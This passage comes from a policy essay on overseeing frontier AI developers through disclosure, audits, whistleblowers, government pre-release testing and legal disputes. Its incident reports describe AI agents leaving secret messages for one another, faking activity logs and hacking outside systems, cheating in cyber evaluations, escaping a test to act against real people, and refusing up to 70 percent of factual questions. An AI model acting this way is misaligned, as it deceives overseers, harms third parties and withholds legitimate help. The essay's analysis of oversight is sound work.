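| Government | All of the above, plus plans for training runs and information about models used only inside the company | To prepare for new dangers and enforce the law |

Limiting who sees what answers much of the objection about trade secrets and part of the objection about security. But every extra recipient is another place where information can leak, and foreign spies would have good reason to break into an agency that held the details of every frontier developer's models. Kolt and colleagues therefore say that a government body should receive sensitive information only if it can protect it, understand it, act on it and do so independently. They suggest sending some material to specialised cybersecurity or biosecurity agencies instead of collecting everything in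 one office. They also admit that some information is hard to categorise. A new way to make models follow instructions, for example, can be both a safeguard that competitors ought to share and a commercial secret.

Confidential reporting also prevents the public from knowing whether a regulator has ignored an alarming report. This is a serious weakness if people are supposed to base their trust on the regulator's record. The regulator could publish how many reports it received, how quickly it dealt with them and how often it demanded changes, without revealing the reports' contents.

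Companies' disclosures may also fail to reach the officials best able to act on them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, although the federal government is often better able to act on a threat to national security. A state office that lacks the staff or authority to use these assessments can do little with them.

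Tiered disclosure need not create much extra work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies publish redacted versions of the confidential reports on internal models that they already write for California and New York. The paper acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider checks, but argues that companies have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This would deter a company that expects to be caught more than one that believes only its own staff could discover the truth.

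### Who checks, and who pays

A *third-party audit* is a check of a developer's systems or practices by an independent body. How much it can reveal depends on the auditor's access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, they found that OpenAI's AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

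But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. They could therefore learn very little about whether OpenAI had been careful, though they could learn a lot about what the models did. A company that chooses the scope of its own audit can exclude the most embarrassing questions without withholding any documents from the auditor.

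METR has also assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, and each company gave it access to its most capable ones. This makes the companies easier to compare and lets an outsider examine models the public can't use, but all four took part by choice.

An auditor paid by the developer it audits can also have a financial reason to pass an unsafe one. Suppose the auditor earns $2 million a year from the developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. Failing the developer could cost the auditor $10 million. Passing an unsafe developer could cost it $50 million in penalties and lost business from other clients, but only if someone finds out. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected loss is $5 million, so the auditor does better financially by passing the developer.

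Auditors have less reason to soften their reports if developers pay into a common fund and a regulator assigns the auditors, because a harsh report then doesn't put their next contract at risk. Good evidence for this comes from pollution auditing, in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories kept hiring their own auditors. Others got auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with repeat measurements to check their work. The assigned auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

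The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much the method of payment mattered by itself. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging a frontier model, which very few organisations have the skills to do. If only three or four auditors are competent, random assignment may not make them very independent, since each will eventually work with every large developer. California's new register of auditors could help by setting standards for independence, but its value will depend partly on who pays the auditors.

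### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that an audit's terms exclude. For example, an engineer can report that managers ignored a warning in May, even if the auditor's contract starts in June. An employee's tip can also give officials the reason they need to investigate a company.

SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that employers must tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened some of the safeguards. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. These employees are likely to understand a safety problem, but a server administrator who notices strange traffic, or a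 contractor who labels training data, may have the crucial evidence and less protection.

Even with full legal protection, an employee who reports a problem may lose friends, future work in a small industry and shares worth more than their salary. Employees can also be wrong, particularly in a large company where each team sees only part of the system. A whistleblower's report is therefore most useful when an auditor or regulator has the power to investigate it.

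### Whether well-documented companies are safer

None of these audits tests whether companies with better documents have safer models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could reduce risk, but they state this as an assumption. It is plausible because a company that has to write down its danger thresholds must at least decide what they are. However, a company can also write an excellent framework and ignore it. xAI promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company may also be careful without writing much down.

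OpenAI's record shows the limits of these scores. It ranked first on the White House commitments and second on the Seoul frameworks, but its models later broke into another company. The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI was less careful than lower-scoring companies, which may have missed or not disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement.

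Researchers could compare scores with the number of incidents at each company, but most known incidents are ones that companies chose to disclose, so the most open companies would look the most dangerous. The comparison would be fairer if every company had to report the same kinds of incident and inspectors checked a random sample of each company's logs for unreported incidents.

The quality of a safety process is also hard to judge from a description of it. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for having danger thresholds, whether or not they were set at the right level. A company whose thresholds are too high for any model to reach in time can score as well as one that set them carefully.

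## Case studies of cooperation and conflict between developers and governments

Government testers need to work with a model directly to learn how it behaves, because public documents can't show this. In Britain and the United States, they need the developer's permission to do so. Officials have now tested many models this way, so there is a record of what they and the developers did when the results were unwelcome.

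### How a voluntary test works

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to OpenAI's Astra, followed these steps in November 2026.

1. The company and the institute agree to work together. Either can leave. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements of this kind with what is now CAISSI in August 2024.
2. The company provides the model, often before release. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, because those safeguards would have made it refuse much of the test.
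3. The testers do what they can in the time available. They had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.
4. The testers tell the developer what they found. The developer decides what to change and what to put in its system card, which OpenAI published on 17 November.
5. The institute publishes its own account if it chooses to. This one came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

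CAISSI's tests are also voluntary, but while the centre isn't publishing, the public learns about its findings mainly when a company mentions them.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Those researchers can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. An AI testing institute can buy access to a released model in much the same way, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one or turn off its safeguards.

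### How the terms changed from 2024 to 2026

The list of publications kept by the AI Security Institute shows how far its access has widened.

| Date | What the institute reported | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | It had begun testing models before release | Access to unreleased models |
| May 2024 | Results for five models, which it identified only by colour | Public results, though readers couldn't tell whose they were |
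| November and December 2024 | Joint tests with its US counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Named models that both governments had tested before release |
| September 2025 | Continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on security | Access to the companies' safeguards as well as their models |
| November 2025 | Alignment tests that included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 | Testing for misalignment as well as dangerous abilities |
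| July 2026 | Attempts to get past the monitors that companies use internally | Access to systems that customers never see |
| December 2026 | Break-ins by two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network | A test with no deliberately planted way in |

By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 28 days after the model's release, and the one on o1 appeared 13 days after. Publication hasn't become any faster since then, as the report on GPT-6.2 Astra also took about two weeks. A hospital deciding on launch day whether to adopt a model still has to rely on the company's account.

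Four days of access is becoming a tighter limit because tests are taking longer. A typical run on the institute's newest network took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Testers can start many runs at once, but they need time to read what the model did, and in July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Access hasn't widened everywhere. Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Members of Parliament criticized Google, but it faced no legal penalty. Cooperation between the two governments' testers has also changed. The British institute lists only one later joint assessment with CAISSI of a named model, Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer had no part in the 2024 agreements.

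### The result for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a good example of what the public can get from this process. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company, with realistic defences. The institute built it over five months with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute gave each model only a high-level goal and no human help.

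| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because a model with a 78 percent success rate would do equally well about one time in twenty. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck, and in April the institute had only just seen a model complete a much easier network.

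Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reviews the limits the institute published with its results. Nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show whether the models would escape notice. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary user could do. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than this test revealed.

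The report lets outsiders rely less on OpenAI's word for its Critical rating. The institute has independently found that both models can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, which is one of OpenAI's criteria for that rating.

The institute has so far run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so readers can't tell how a model from Anthropic or Google would have done. A company that stays out of such a test also avoids an alarming headline. The institute plans to test other companies' models, which would reduce that advantage.

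At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, which even CAISSI could easily afford. The main expense was five months of expert work on a network that the models beat the first time the institute used it.

### Whether the tests changed anything

The best public evidence that government testing improves models comes from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says that the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general way around one of its safeguards and that it had restructured the safeguard in response.

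These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern problems that a company wants fixed and can fix quickly. Public cases in which a government tester's finding stopped a release are much harder to find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute as helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, which is closer to what it has demonstrably done than stopping releases.

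OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. These measures came after the institute's test, but OpenAI had treated the earlier Astra as Critical since September and would have needed strong safeguards anyway.

A government test that went wrong also contributed to a much larger change. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took part in a routine cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute. The institute said the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this and another incident. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing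 clusters and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

The institute's test was supposed to be contained, so the incident was the institute's failure as well as the model's. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security, and in October published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. A developer deciding whether to share its next model now has a reason to ask how safe the testing environment is.

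There is some evidence that repeated dealings built trust that could survive bad news. On 28 September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Six weeks later, OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which suggests that access did not depend on favourable results.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to continue. An official evaluation is useful to a company that wants customers and lawmakers to believe its risk ratings, and refusing a test right after a bad result would have looked bad. The British institute also can't fine a company or block a release, so OpenAI risks less by showing it a model than by showing one to a regulator. The record supports the claim that companies came to trust the institute with more of their systems, but it is weaker evidence that the public should trust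 the companies, because they still choose which models to submit and when.

### Cooperation among developers

Developers can also check one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. According to the companies' *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

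A competitor is a useful tester because it has the skills and no wish to flatter its rival. It also has an incentive to make that rival look bad, so it helps that both companies published their findings. But the companies tested only publicly available models, not the unreleased systems that worry regulators most.

The companies kept this work going through a commercial dispute. On 1 August 2025, Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* that Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

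Sharing warnings is easier than sharing models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public can't see how much they have exchanged since.

Competition law permits some kinds of cooperation much more readily than others. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break this law by sharing cybersecurity information if the sharing was properly designed. A warning about a flaw lets competitors fix their products without affecting prices or release dates.

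An agreement between rivals to delay their next models is legally much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. A good motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

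In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The need for government support was also part of the case for a letter that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed in July. They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics called the letter naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, and objected that the industry could stop the work itself.

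A company can lose by slowing down alone, so the objection that the industry could stop by itself is only partly right. A report that Fudan University summarises therefore proposed that laboratories in several countries stop at the same time, under verification. American laboratories could find it hard to arrange even their part of this without legal protection.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, unlike the summer pause. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work that included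 alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

A delay might be more convincing than a promise because delaying costs something. Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it reveals what kind of person or company is taking it. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that this works only when the action costs less for a sender who has the quality being signaled than for an imitator.

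Suppose a six-week delay costs any developer $3 billion in lost sales. A careful developer uses the time for security work worth $2 billion to it, so its net cost is $1 billion. A careless developer does nothing useful with the time and bears the full $3 billion. If a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion, only the careful developer gains by delaying, so outsiders can tell the two apart by whether they delay. If the reputation is worth $4 billion, both gain by delaying, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

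The value of that reputation may well have been rising. Stanton notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress and were considering AI legislation. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed what such legislation should contain. This doesn't make the stated reasons false, but a less careful company could have found a similar delay worthwhile.

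A signal also has to be visible, and outsiders can't see when a training run was due to start or whether a chip shortage would have delayed it anyway. Anthropic has an unusually good way to address this doubt, because in September it committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this work has begun. If those evaluators confirmed the original schedule and what staff did with the extra weeks, the announcement would be much closer to verifiable disclosure than to a claim outsiders can't check.

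The six-week delay could set Anthropic back considerably and still do little for everyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

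That is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so its exact size is uncertain. It also excludes any benefit from better security at Anthropic.

Amodei hopes for a larger effect through imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still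 far too low.

After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions. The November delay was less ad hoc than a reaction to an accident would have been, but Anthropic still set the standard, chose the length and could have ended the delay early.

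### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While Anthropic was giving government testers access to its models, it was fighting the US military in court. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

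The Pentagon held that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. A democratic argument supports this position, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic held that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law didn't anticipate.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence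 its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is based on the risk of hidden action, since a general who depends on Claude can't be sure that Anthropic won't change how it behaves with an update. But that risk exists with any developer that keeps control of its model, including those that accept every use the Pentagon proposes. The military could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy on its own computers, which would be a more direct remedy than excluding one company.

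The dispute may also affect what other developers tell officials. Anthropic said openly which uses it thought unsafe and then lost business. A company that shares those doubts now has a reason to keep quiet about them, or to build limits into a model without explaining them, and either would leave the government knowing less.

### The September accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei and five other technology leaders signed the White House accord. Their companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls should cover whether models hack other systems, an internal team should also check that the controls work, and the committee should make sure any problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety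 standards.

This is a sensible design for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. Its weakness is that the reports go to the company's board, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. On average, companies left public evidence of keeping only about half of their commitments to the Biden White House. The new promises will probably leave less public evidence because they mostly concern work inside the company.

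The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Trump has resisted new AI rules and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Signing requires little of a developer that wants stricter law and keeps the subject open, while a developer that doesn't want it can use the accord to argue that no law is necessary. The wording suits both because it says that legislation "may" eventually make sense.

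On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people in charge had the information and didn't act on it. The board committee is the part of the accord that could prevent a repeat, but only if its members are willing to overrule executives.

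The White House could make the accord much easier to check without a new law. It could ask each company to publish its auditor's name, who selected the auditor and when the board received the first report, so that a company that had done nothing would have to disclose that or lie.

### The trade commission's inquiry

The FTC has taken a less friendly approach. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

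The commission is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which could give voluntary promises some legal force. Even if no law requires a company to make a particular safety claim, the commission can ask whether a claim the company made to its customers was true. A subpoena requires an answer, unlike the letter that members of Congress sent to both companies in August.

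Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The company could also suspect the motives of an administration that was opposing it in court, although the commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, whose president had signed the accord. The commission hasn't announced any findings, so it is too early to say whether either company deceived anyone.

An inquiry of this kind can discourage the openness it depends on. Much of what outsiders know about the summer's incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. If those disclosures lead to subpoenas while a competitor that disclosed less receives none, companies will have a reason to disclose less in future. The commission could reduce this effect by asking every frontier developer for the same records and counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour.

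### What separates the cases

| Case | Can the company refuse? | What the public sees | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing | Yes | Reports on named models, often after release | A government institute that relies on the company for access | Bad publicity |
| CAISSI's testing | Yes | No new reports since it stopped publishing | A centre that informally reports to the White House | None |
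| Anthropic's delay | It was the company's own choice | An essay | Outside evaluators whom Anthropic invited | Loss of reputation |
| Pentagon designation | No | Court rulings | Judges | Loss of government business |
| September accord | Yes | No reporting duty to the public | An auditor who reports to the company's board | None announced |
| Trade commission inquiry | No | Little so far | Investigators with legal powers | Binding orders, and fines for breaking them |

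Companies' freedom to refuse seems to have made access easier to get but less reliable. OpenAI might have been slower to hand over a model without its safeguards if the British institute could have used the result to block a launch. But the institute had no remedy when Google gave it a model late. Voluntary access works best when a company expects to benefit from the test, which may not be the case for the models that most need testing.

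The British and American testing programmes differ more in what they publish than in their legal power, since neither can compel a company to take part. The British institute's reports, including one on its own accident, let people judge its work in a way they can't judge the recent work of CAISI, the American body, however good that work is.

A tester that is independent of the developer can still be biased if it depends on someone else with a stake in the result. CAISI's critics worry about its dependence on the White House. The British institute belongs to a government that calls AI central to its "mission of national renewal" and has reasons to stay friendly with the companies. Publishing the methods and limits of each test, as the institute did for Zero Energy, lets other experts check for signs that the conclusions were softened.

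Penalties discourage only the conduct they punish. Anthropic lost business because of the Pentagon's designation, which came after it tried to restrict how the military used its model. Another company can avoid the same penalty by asking for fewer restrictions. The trade commission can punish false safety claims, which a company can avoid by telling the truth or by claiming less. Neither penalty applies directly to skipping a test or hiding a dangerous result from a government tester, the conduct that voluntary testing is least able to prevent.
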